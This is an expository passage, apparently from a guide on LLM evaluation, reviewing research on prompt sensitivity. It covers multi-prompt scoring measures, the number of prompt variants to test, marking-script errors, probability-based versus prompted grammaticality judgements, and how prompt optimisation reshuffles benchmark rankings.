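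Saturation is meaningless on its own, since a model that scores 0.10 under every prompt has a perfect saturation of 1. The combined score can fall when a model improves. On a rhyming task in the study by Mizrahi and colleagues, Vicuna-13B had a maximum of 0.74 and an average of 0.15, which gives a combined score of 0.30. If its best template had scored 0.84 and the others had stayed the same, the average over about 240 templates would hardly have changed, but the combined score would have fallen to 0.26. The average and the maximum, reported side by side, are easier to interpret than the combined score.

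The study is now mainly of historical interest. It covered 39 tasks and 20 models: four from OpenAI and 16 open ones with at most 15 billion parameters. For 25 of the tasks, the team had GPT-3.5-Turbo write an average of more than 200 paraphrases of the prompt template per task, and ran each valid one on 100 items. They used Kendall's $W$ to measure how similarly the templates ranked the models. It is 1 if every template gives the same ranking and near 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word that lacks a given letter, $W$ was between 0.27 and 0.54. On 15 harder reasoning tasks, it was between 0.63 and 0.87.

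Tiny edits had large and opposite effects on different models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. Some of these swings may have come from marking that was strict about the form of the answer. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and Romanou and colleagues measured only small losses from rewording for Claude Opus 4.5, so such swings are not inevitable. The argument for choosing the measure to fit the purpose doesn't depend on how large the swings are.

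### The case for the worst prompt

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) argue that evaluators should report a model's lowest score across prompt wordings. Ordinary users can't be expected to master prompt writing, and someone with a single question has no labelled examples for comparing wordings. Real requests also rarely divide into a fixed instruction and a changing input, so averaging over instruction templates misses much of the variation in what users write.

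The team took the requests in a small benchmark of open-ended tasks and added ten paraphrases of each. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and people then reviewed and revised them. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's reply with its own and estimated the chance that the model's reply was better, so a score of 50 means the two are on par. The results for four of the seven models show how much the choice of measure matters.

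| Model | Original wording | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5 | 5.4 | 20.0 | 39.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6 | 4.2 | 21.8 | 45.3 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 29.6 | 8.7 | 31.0 | 62.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.2 | 9.4 | 29.2 | 54.9 |

Llama beats Gemma on the original wording and the worst score but trails it on the average and best scores. Mistral leads ChatGPT on every measure except the worst score.

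For the "worst" score in this table, Cao and colleagues picked the worst wording separately for each request and then averaged the results. The minimum in the invented table is instead the score of a single prompt. The two measures can differ greatly. In the earlier example of the fork and the napkin, each template got a different item right, so the worst template scores 50%, but the average of the worst results for each item is 0%. A report should state which of the two it uses.

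Picking the best or worst wording separately for each request also makes the measure very sensitive to chance. If wording had no effect and a model won any comparison with a probability of 30%, then with eleven independent tries per request, the worst result would average almost 0% and the best about 98%. The judge's graded estimates reduce this effect, but an evaluator who wants to attribute low scores to the wording should also run the original prompt eleven times and use the worst result for each request as a comparison.

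There seems to be no way to predict which prompt will score worst. The three Llama models shared a worst wording on only 2% of requests, and across all seven models the overlap was close to zero. Neither a prompt's perplexity (how improbable its text is under the model) nor the model's internal activity predicted which wording would fail. An evaluator therefore has to run the variants on every model, and the "worst score" reported is the lowest among the variants tried, not among all possible wordings.

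More recent work suggests that the concern still applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. A Princeton University comment describes tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and late 2025. The agents often coped well with real technical faults, such as a service timing out, but rewording a request without changing its meaning could make them fail or act differently.

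### Writing and checking the variants

Either people or a language model can write the variants. People are slower, but their prompts are more varied, and newly written text is unlikely to be in a model's training data. For 14 of their tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues used 7 to 12 templates per task that other researchers had written by hand after the models were trained. The rankings still changed from template to template, so machine paraphrasing is unlikely to explain their main result.

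Mizrahi and colleagues tried three ways of producing machine paraphrases: asking for a rewrite, asking for a description of the task and then new templates, and splitting that second process into three separate requests. An annotator judged 90% of the paraphrases correct for the simple language tasks and 84% for the reasoning tasks, and no method was best on both. Removing the faulty paraphrases hardly changed the ranking of the models, so the team concluded that manual checks may be unnecessary.

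That conclusion is reasonable for an average over 200 templates, but risky for a handful and even riskier for a worst score. If 15% of paraphrases are faulty, a set of ten unchecked ones has about an 80% chance of including at least one. A paraphrase that changes the question is also likely to get the lowest score, so its score may become the headline result.

A reworded prompt passes the check if every item keeps its correct answer and the prompt still asks for the same form of answer. For example, the base template could be "How well does 'fork' fit the instrument role of 'eat'? Reply with a number from 0 to 1."

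| Proposed variant | Decision |
|---|---|
| "From 0 to 1, how suitable is 'fork' as the instrument of 'eat'? Reply with a number." | Keep. The question and the form of the answer are the same. |
| "From 0 to 1, how common is it to eat with a fork?" | Reject. It asks about frequency, not fit. |
| "Is a fork a suitable instrument for eating?" | Reject. It invites a yes or no. |
| The base question, with five labels to choose from in place of a number | Test separately. The question is the same, but the marking changes. |

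The second variant is easy to miss because forks are both common and suitable, so the answer for this item barely changes. The answer for "fingers", the awkward case described earlier, could change a lot. A reviewer should therefore try each variant on awkward items as well as typical ones. Since Ferretti's students rated frequency, the evaluator also has to choose the question for the whole test before writing variants of it.

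A second reviewer who does not know which prompt is the original can catch errors that the author overlooks. In a study by Mizrahi and colleagues, two annotators checked 375 paraphrases and agreed on 95% of those for the language tasks and 92% of those for the reasoning tasks. However, when most paraphrases are fine, annotators can often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.77 for the language tasks and only 0.49 for the reasoning tasks.

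Machine paraphrases may sound alike even when they are correct. Cao and colleagues encouraged variety and measured it by edit distance, the number of word changes needed to turn one prompt into another. The average distance was 0.72 of a prompt's length, so the wording varied a lot. But prompts that share few words can still share a style, such as complete, polite and carefully punctuated sentences. Users also write fragments, omit punctuation and put the question last. A hundred paraphrases from one model may therefore represent users' prompts poorly. They may also be easier for models to answer, as Romanou and colleagues suspected of their own paraphrases.

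An evaluator can collect prompts from several people and more than one model, record who or what wrote each, and average the scores for each group separately. If the averages differ, the evaluator should publish each group's average. Layout changes should form their own group because they often change scores more than rewording does.

### How many variants to run

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, offer a way to calculate the number. Let $S$ be the set of all meaning-preserving variants that the evaluator is willing to count, and let $\varepsilon_M(s)$ be the score of model $M$ under variant $s$. Their "method of moments" describes how scores vary across $S$ by two quantities, the mean and the variance:

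$$\mu_1 = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \varepsilon_M(s), \qquad \mu_2 = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \big(\varepsilon_M(s) - \mu_1\big)^2$$

Nobody can run all of $S$, because choices of phrasing, labels and order multiply into thousands of prompts. The evaluator runs a random sample $S'$ of $n$ variants instead. The evaluation counts as reliable if, for both quantities,

$$P\big(|\mu_i(M,S') - \mu_i(M,S)| > \epsilon\big) < \delta$$

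Lior and colleagues suggest $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$. The sample mean should then fall within one percentage point of the true mean at least 90% of the time.

To find $n$, the evaluator runs a cheap reference model on a large number of variants, 100 in the paper, and treats the result as the truth. The evaluator then draws many smaller samples from these 100 and records how far each sample's result is from the full result. $n$ is the smallest sample size that keeps nearly all of these errors within $\epsilon$. The evaluator then runs every model on $n$ random variants and reports the whole distribution of scores, for example as a box plot.

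The team applied this method to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on three question-answering benchmarks. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were leading models at the time, but they were still substantially sensitive to the prompt. The models' score ranges often overlapped, so an evaluator could have chosen a prompt to support a preferred ranking. The number of prompt variants needed differed between models and between benchmarks. The small Llama 3.1 8B needed more than the 70B model, which suggests that evaluators can use a cheap model to estimate a safe number of variants for a larger one. But both models come from the same family, so this is weak evidence for using Llama to plan a test of Claude.

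A rough calculation gives similar guidance without the 100 runs. If scores across prompts follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of $n$ random prompts meets the 90% target when

$$n \geq \left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

| Standard deviation across prompts | Prompts for a margin of 1 point | Prompts for a margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 | 1 |
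| 2.4 points | 16 | 4 |
| 5 points | 68 | 17 |
| 8.8 points | 210 | 53 |

The 2.4 points are the earlier estimate, based on the typical spread that Sclar and colleagues found across formats, and the 8.8 points are GPT-4o's standard deviation across the separators that Su and colleagues tried. An evaluator who does not know $\sigma$ can run about ten prompts, estimate it from the results and then decide whether to add more. This takes little compute on a small semantic benchmark, since running 16 templates on the 248 Ferretti items requires 3,968 short replies.

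The formula also shows two weaknesses in the recipe. With 100 reference variants, the recipe's answer can never exceed 100 variants, even where the model would need 210. The same margin of 0.01 is also far too loose for the variance, which is in squared units. A standard deviation of 5 points is a variance of only 0.0025, so an estimate of zero would pass. The recipe is useful for the mean, but an evaluator who cares about the spread should set a separate margin for it.

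No such calculation exists for the best and worst scores, which depend on how many prompts the evaluator tries. A report should give the number of prompts beside these scores, and two models' best or worst scores are comparable only if both models were tested with the same number. Testing more prompts does not reduce the error from having few test items, and how to divide a budget between prompts and test items is a separate problem.

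### What to publish

NIST released AI 800-2 as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The final text could appear under a new number, because NIST used the number SP 2400-801 for a later draft on a different type of evaluation, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). In the meantime, the July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the AI 800-2 draft and gives evaluators a detailed list of what to record.

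For a test with several prompts, a useful record contains:

- the full text of every prompt, including any solved examples, and who or what wrote it;
- the exact model version, the provider and the date of the run;
- the temperature, reasoning effort, length limit and number of repeated runs;
- the scoring code and its version;
- the score under every prompt and the mark on every item;
- the prompts and settings that the evaluator tried and dropped, with the reasons.

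The provider belongs on the list because two companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision, which can change its answers. The last entry matters most when reporting a best score, because readers can't judge that score without knowing how many candidates it was chosen from.

The NIST draft asks evaluators to consider publishing item-level results alongside totals, and it describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. It also warns that a statistical analysis may leave out variation from the prompt format. The Princeton University comment asks NIST to go further and have evaluators report how scores change when prompts are reworded. It also calls for several runs of every task, because a single run can't show whether a model fails the same items every time or different ones. The Princeton researchers use five runs themselves.

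Developers have one good reason to withhold some details of a test, since a published test can end up in the training data of later models. Mizrahi and colleagues note that the papers introducing GPT-4, Gemini, PaLM and LLaMA did not disclose the instruction templates behind their scores, and they accept such leakage as a possible reason. But an evaluator can publish the template and the score for each prompt while keeping the test items private.

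The result for the two invented models can be reported in two sentences: "Over five prompts, chosen before testing, Model B averaged 0.73 (range 0.70 to 0.76) and Model A averaged 0.68 (range 0.48 to 0.86). Model A scored higher on two of the five." A product team can see from this that Model A is worth testing further with its best prompt, and a safety team can see that Model A once scored below 0.5.

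## Checking whether the scoring rule causes the differences

In the invented comparison above, Model A scored 0.48 under one prompt and 0.86 under another. The wording may have changed which answers the model gave, or it may have changed only how the model wrote them, and the marking script scored the same answers differently. A better script would remove the difference only in the second case, so the evaluator needs to find out which one it is.

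### How a right answer loses its mark

A script can miss a rating that the model gave, as with the fork item earlier. A new template can make this more common by changing how the model phrases its reply. If the script records the missed rating as 0, one such reply can sharply lower a correlation. In the earlier example with four nouns, replacing the 0.95 for fork with 0 lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to -0.2.

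Other mismatches have the same effect. A template may number the options from 1 to 4 while the answer key uses letters. If a template shows the answer format with a placeholder, such as "Answer: [choice]", the model may copy the placeholder instead of filling it in (template echo).

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows how much one faulty prompt template can distort a study. Messing tested three models on MMLU questions and estimated how much each source of error contributed to the variance of the score. Under four prompts, accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies were cut off. Marking those replies wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts to 70%. If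 the other sources of error stayed the same size, the variance due to prompts would have grown more than eightyfold.

Messing excluded the fifth prompt under a general rule that variants must keep the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. That makes sense for a study of what models know. A company that planned to use the fifth prompt with the same length limit should count the cut-off replies as failures, because its customers would receive them. Either way, the evaluator should set the rule before seeing the scores.

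Format failures can also make a new technique look better than it is. One team reported that a small added network, called a router, raised accuracy by choosing which of a model's layers to skip or repeat for each question. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, reran the work and traced the router's gain to better-formatted answers. A single fixed choice of layers, applied to every question, did even better than the router. They also built their own version of the router, using more data, a different search and a prompt that already secured the format. This router's first choice was the unmodified model in all six cases.

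### Three checks

The quickest check is to count, for each prompt, the replies in which the script found no answer. The table gives invented results for 200 items.

| | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked right | 150 | 118 |
| Marked wrong | 46 | 36 |
| No answer found | 4 | 46 |
| Score if unread replies count as wrong | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Score if the evaluator drops them | 76.5% | 76.6% |
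| Score after a person reads them | 76.0% | 75.5% |

With $c$ replies marked right and $u$ unread out of $n$, and no other marking errors, the true score lies between two bounds:

$$\frac{c}{n} \le \text{score} \le \frac{c+u}{n}$$

The range is 75% to 77% for template A and 59% to 82% for template B. Because the ranges overlap, no one can tell whether the 16-point gap reflects a difference in the model's answers without reading the 46 replies. Dropping those replies happens to give nearly the right result here, because 33 of the 46 were correct, about the same proportion as in the rest. If the rambling replies had come mainly on hard questions, dropping them would have made template B's score too high.

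The count misses replies from which the script extracted the wrong text, such as the 1 in "0.95 out of 1". The evaluator should also read a random sample of replies for each template, including some that the script marked right. If the script misreads a tenth of replies, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one misreading. On a set as small as Ferretti's 248 items, one person can read every reply to the lowest-scoring template.

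The third check is to mark the same replies again by a second method, such as a more flexible script, a person or an LLM judge, although the choice of judge introduces its own error. Because the replies stay the same, any change in the scores comes from the marking. If the gap between templates closes, the first script caused it. If the gap remains, the answers themselves probably differ. For thematic fit, a judge should only copy out the final rating. If it were asked whether the rating is right, the score would partly reflect its own opinion of how well forks or napkins fit.

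### How much sensitivity remains after better marking

In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues applied a second marking method on a large scale and concluded that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from the evaluation, not the models. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks. Three were multiple-choice science tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the much harder GPQA Diamond). The others required written answers to questions about stories (NarrativeQA), mathematics (MATH) and facts (SimpleQA).

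Each benchmark had 12 templates. For the multiple-choice tests, the templates differed in the instruction, the option labels and the requested form of the answer. The usual scoring method for these tests was log-likelihood, which the team could apply only to the four open models. In the alternative method, each model wrote a reply, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged it against the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, to 90%. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points under the LLM judge.

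Hua and colleagues attribute such differences to rigid marking that misses valid answers. That explanation does not quite fit this case, because log-likelihood scoring does not use a written answer, so the two procedures are not marking the same replies. One of the templates suggests a likely cause. It asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]", which starts with "I". If the software compares the probabilities of the four letters at the start of the reply, it is comparing continuations that the model was unlikely to write.

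NarrativeQA and MATH offer a cleaner test, since both methods marked written answers. On NarrativeQA, the usual method counts overlapping words, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the answer key has "50 years". On MATH, the usual method uses algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the model rankings from different templates. For the last column, people marked one model's replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

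| Benchmark | Usual scoring | LLM judge, same models | LLM judge, all seven models | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | not tested | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none available | none available | 0.81 | 88% |

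The MATH result shows that a carefully written script can be as stable as an LLM judge. On NarrativeQA, however, scoring by word overlap probably caused much of the instability.

The multiple-choice results are less clear-cut than they first appear. For GPQA, agreement across the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. The higher figure of 0.90 includes three additional commercial models, and adding models that are clearly stronger than the rest makes any ranking more stable. Swapping two separate pairs of neighbours in a ranking of four gives a correlation of 0.6, so at 0.50 the rankings still differed considerably. The four models may have had nearly equal scores, in which case very small changes would be enough to reorder them. But an evaluator choosing between them would still have needed more than one template.

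The human marking shows that individual answers also changed. Three students marked Gemma-2's replies on GPQA, and the mark was the same across all 12 templates on only 26 of the 50 questions (52%). On the other 24, the model answered correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. Since people did the marking and the model ran without random sampling, neither a faulty script nor sampling randomness caused these changes.

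Like Sadrieh's item-level gap, the 52% makes the instability look worse than it was, because a question counts even if only one template gives it a different mark. Corrected for chance, agreement between the templates was 0.67 (Fleiss' kappa). If Gemma-2 got between 30% and 70% of the questions right, two templates gave different marks on about 15% of them. Gains and losses of that size can cancel out in the average score, as they did for the fork and the napkin.

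The study also kept the answer options in the same order in all 12 multiple-choice templates, so it did not test the change that lowered consistency most in the study by Kamal and colleagues. On ARC-Challenge, the models averaged between 83% and 96% when the judge scored their answers, which leaves few wrong answers for a better prompt to correct.

The judge also introduced some variation. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemini's scores across templates was 2 points when Gemini judged its own answers but 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them, so most of Gemini's apparent sensitivity came from the judge. The judge and the students agreed almost perfectly on the multiple-choice tests but less on NarrativeQA, where kappa was 0.67. The students also agreed least with one another on NarrativeQA, which suggests that its answers were hard to mark.

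Hua and colleagues found the same pattern in an older model, Llama-2-7B. Using the judge reduced the standard deviation of the model's scores from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised their average from 37% to 56%. Some of the large effects that researchers reported in 2023 may therefore be partly due to scoring. The claim that the differences are an artefact of scoring is well supported for average scores under different instructions and labels, but it does not extend to individual answers, which matter to anyone who studies particular words or sentences.

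### Prompts that do not state the task

Some of the instability comes from prompts that omit the task. A minimal prompt for classifying film reviews might contain only the review and the word "Sentiment:". An instruction prompt also states the task and lists the permitted labels. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten prompts of each kind on film reviews, news topics and MMLU. The study used base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models, and scored them in two ways: from the labels' probabilities and from the text the models generated.

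The table shows how much the two choices affect the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Each entry is the average over ten prompts, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Test and scoring method | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, label probabilities | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) |
| Film reviews, written text | 4.1% (3.6) | 72.7% (21.3) |
| MMLU, label probabilities | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |

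The 4.1% score is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. With a minimal prompt, the model often carried on writing about the film and never gave a label. On MMLU, stating the task removed almost all of the variation between prompts. But with instructions alone, the scores for written answers about films still had a standard deviation of 21 points.

Instructions also lowered some scores. When Pecher and colleagues used label probabilities to score the base Llama 3.2 3B on film reviews, adding instructions lowered its average from 82.6% to 77.6% and more than doubled the standard deviation. Under the same scoring method, all the base models did worse on news topics with instructions. Adding two solved examples per label improved results most consistently, especially with instruction-tuned models. With minimal prompts on film reviews, the examples raised the instruction-tuned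 Llama 3.1's average from 84.8% to 95.1% and reduced the standard deviation from 4.0 to 0.4.

The study suggests a useful check for log-likelihood scoring, where there are no replies to read. For each prompt, the evaluator adds up the probabilities of all the permitted labels. A very low total means the model was about to write something other than a label. On news topics, the base Llama 3.1 gave the four labels a combined probability of about 0.06% under minimal prompts and about 32% under instruction prompts.

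The minimal prompts with the 0.06% total produced higher accuracy on news topics than the instruction prompts did, so labels with low probabilities can still be in the right order. Pecher and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe choices based on such small numbers as more or less random. Within each type of prompt, though, the prompts that gave the labels more probability also gave better accuracy, so a low total is a good reason to inspect a prompt but not enough to reject it.

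The team also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. In most cases, the middle layers contained enough information to classify the texts well under either type of prompt, but the last layers lost much of it. This supports the view that a model can score low because it fails to produce the label, even when it has the information needed to classify the text.

Missing instructions cannot explain all prompt sensitivity. Pecher and colleagues say Sclar's study used underspecified prompts, but they note that Mizrahi's and Habba's teams gave proper instructions and still found large effects. The evidence from Pecher's team covers only three datasets and one family of models, none of them recent.

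### Asking a model or measuring its probabilities

A dispute in linguistics shows how the scoring method can reverse a conclusion about what models know. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and an early ChatGPT, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They asked about each of 80 sentences ten times. The sentences covered eight grammatical phenomena, and half were grammatical.

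The models answered only 57.2% of the questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They said yes 74.7% of the time, and none did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Davinci3 did very well on the grammatical sentences, but it said yes 89.1% of the time overall. When asked the same question ten times, the models gave their less common answer 1.84 times on average. The 80 human participants did much better on the ungrammatical sentences and became more consistent with repetition.

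In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied that the question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each sentence with a version that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested and compared the two probabilities. Davinci2 and davinci3 gave the grammatical version the higher probability in all or nearly all pairs, except for sentences with several nested clauses. People also did badly on those, getting 47.1% correct. The probability gaps predicted which sentences people would accept, with correlations of about 0.7 in absolute value.

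Hu and colleagues also repeated the original task with the exact prompt that the human participants had seen, which asked for "C" (correct) or "N" (not correct). Davinci3's bias towards yes disappeared, but davinci2's remained, and both models still scored near chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants, so even in 2024 not all language models did poorly when asked directly.

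The answer key was also disputed. It counted "themselves" as wrong when it referred to one person, although some speakers accept that use. It also counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, although 43% of participants accepted such sentences. As with thematic fit, a model's disagreement with the key can be partly due to the key itself.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) had already explained why the two methods can give different results. To test whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, an evaluator can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" is more probable than "is". Alternatively, the evaluator can quote the phrase and ask the model which word is likely to come next. Answering correctly requires the same knowledge of agreement plus the ability to answer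 questions about language, and nothing in training guarantees that the two results will match.

Hu and Levy compared the methods in four experiments on six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. Direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as asking. One experiment, which is close to thematic fit, used 395 pairs of sentences such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", and there the davinci models also did fairly well with one form of question. The less a task resembled predicting the next word, the less the two methods agreed. Hu and Levy concluded that a poor result from asking does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. They tested no chat models and gave no solved examples, so the gap may be smaller for current systems.

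Dentella's team replied that if critics can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, nobody can disprove the claim that models have human-like language ability. In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) added that the paired test was easier because it compared two sentences, whereas people had judged one at a time. The best single probability cut-off they found for separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences classified only 58% to 60% of sentences correctly.

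They also found a marking error that counting unread replies would miss. One model had replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and Hu's team had counted it as a correct "C". The reply looks more like a continuation of the test sentence than a judgement about it. Evaluators should therefore also read replies that the script marked right, although one example does not show how common such errors were.

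Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answered the argument about the cut-off. A sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message, as well as on its grammar. Suppose a message $m$ has one grammatical form $s$, speakers make an error with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and $K$ different errors are equally likely. For an ungrammatical version $s'$ with one error, and ignoring other messages it might express,

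$$P(s) \approx P(m)(1-\varepsilon), \qquad P(s') \approx P(m)\,\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}, \qquad \frac{P(s)}{P(s')} \approx \frac{K}{\varepsilon}$$

The probability of the message cancels out within a pair but not between unrelated sentences. Suppose an error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable, and a sentence about "he" is 100,000 times as probable as the same sentence about "Cordelia". Then the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" is still 100 times as probable as the grammatical "Cordelia went to the store herself", so no single probability cut-off could classify both correctly.

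The team tested the theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In the English data, the models scored a randomly chosen grammatical sentence above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after adjustments for length and word frequency. Within matched pairs, they scored the grammatical version higher about 80% of the time. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is only about five percentage points for the best adjusted measure, and the two figures don't come from exactly the same sentences.

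*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, that a sentence can have low probability for reasons other than bad grammar. The researchers compared sentences about craving "a glass of cold water" with versions that ended in "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops". All eight models gave semantically odd versions like "cold laptops" a lower probability on average than ungrammatical versions like "water cold". For seven of the eight, versions like "cold tears" did not differ significantly in probability from the ungrammatical ones.

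This means that a large probability gap alone cannot show what is wrong with a sentence, though a well-matched pair, in which only the grammar differs, is still a valid test. The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Matched pairs test whether a model's predictions reflect a grammatical distinction, while direct questions test whether it can report that distinction to a user. Someone who plans to use a chatbot as a grammar checker needs the second result, even if the model's probabilities track the grammar very well.

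For a semantic benchmark, it is useful that probabilities respond to meaning, but they also respond to how common a word is. A model might give "spoon" a higher probability than "chopsticks" after "She ate the noodles with" partly because "spoon" is the more common word. An evaluator can reduce this effect with an adjustment similar to one that Hu and Wilcox's team used for whole sentences:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \log P(\text{noun} \mid \text{context}) - \log P(\text{noun})$$

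The second term is the noun's general frequency, which the evaluator can estimate from a large collection of text. If the adjusted scores rank the nouns differently from the ratings the model writes when asked, the evaluator should report each method's correlation with human ratings.

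## Giving each model the same prompt-writing effort

Even with sound marking, a comparison is unfair if someone worked harder on one model's prompt than on the other's. Suppose a researcher tries a dozen wordings of a thematic fit template on Model A, keeps the best and then runs Model B with it. This is unfair to Model B even though both models get the same prompt, because the researcher chose the wording that suited Model A and never looked for one that suited Model B. If A scores 74% and B scores 70%, the gap may come from differences between the models, the extra work on A's prompt or both.

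Papers that propose a new method are open to the same bias. When their own method scores low, researchers look for the cause and fix the prompt, but they have less reason to do so when a rival method scores low with its default prompt. The effort behind a score includes the number of wordings tried, the items used to compare them, the money spent on test runs and the prompt writer's experience with that model.

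Researchers can count some of this effort by using prompt optimisation, in which a program automatically produces variants of a basic prompt, scores each one on example items and keeps the best. Some programs have a language model rewrite the instruction, some look for a helpful set of solved examples, and some do both. Researchers can run the same search for every model and see how the comparison changes.

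### What tuning changes on a leaderboard

HELM, a benchmarking framework with public leaderboards, usually gives every model the same fixed prompt. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), Aali, Mohsin and colleagues at Stanford tested how much this matters. They ran six models on seven HELM benchmarks, four of them medical, with five kinds of prompt. One was the HELM default, and they produced the other four with DSPy, a framework for building and optimising prompts. The optimisers had no access to the test items.

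| Prompt | Average of six models | o3 Mini | Qwen3 4B | Extra tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM default, no reasoning requested | 60.5% | 70.9% | 47.8% | 0 |
| Same instruction in DSPy's layout | 61.4% | 73.2% | 49.3% | 138 |
| Step-by-step reasoning added | 66.2% | 72.7% | 59.0% | 164 |
| Reasoning plus selected examples (BFRS) | 66.5% | 73.1% | 60.3% | 1,741 |
| Reasoning, examples and rewritten instruction (MIPROv2) | 66.1% | 73.1% | 60.4% | 1,816 |

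Each model gained about 6 points on average with its best prompt. Nearly all of this gain came from asking for step-by-step reasoning, which raised the average from 61.4% to 66.2%. The two optimisers averaged 66.3%, although they made the prompts about ten times longer. In a separate check on a medical calculation test, the instructions and examples stayed the same and only the reasoning varied. GPT-4o scored 19.9% without step-by-step reasoning and 26.8% with it.

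o3 Mini, the only one of the six models that reasons by default, gained the least, at 2.3 points. The HELM default prompt had therefore compared a model that reasons with five that had to answer without reasoning first. On the medical calculation test, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% under the default prompt. With the best prompt for each, Claude led by 35.3% to 34.7%. Claude's lead is far too small to mean anything, but it is important that o3 Mini's 13-point lead disappeared.

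Aali and colleagues report that rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks, in some cases between models that were nearly tied. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3 Mini led Claude by 0.8 points with the default prompt and trailed by 2.2 points with the best prompts, with margins of error of about 3 points on each score. When the scores are averaged over all seven benchmarks, the six models finish in the same order with the default prompt as with their best prompts, but using the default prompt distorted the size of the gaps between models.

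Optimising the prompt sometimes raises scores more than step-by-step reasoning alone. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, Qwen3 4B rose from 65.4% to 75.3% with step-by-step reasoning and to 78.8% with the prompt optimiser MIPROv2. That is just above the public leaderboard's 78.4% for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. But Qwen3 4B had a tuned prompt and DeepSeek-R1 had a default one, so the comparison shows how a small model can look competitive, not that Qwen3 4B is as good.

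### Larger reshuffles and their causes

A second study found much larger changes in rank. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) tuned the instructions for five anonymous models from 2024 on eight datasets, five of them internal to the software company SAP. They compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Tau averaged 0.23, which means about 62% of pairs kept their order, compared with 50% expected from shuffling the models at random. When they also tuned the solved examples, on three public datasets, tau averaged 0.36.

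These figures probably overstate how much tuning matters, because several of the models started with similar scores. On GSM8K, the arithmetic test, all five scored between 80.7% and 85.0% on 300 questions, so a different set of questions could also have reordered them. The team ran each optimisation only once. One internal dataset had only 56 items, and the team tuned on most of them before testing on all 56. The results table also repeats the GSM8K figures for MMLU in three of its four columns, apparently by mistake, so readers cannot check the MMLU results.

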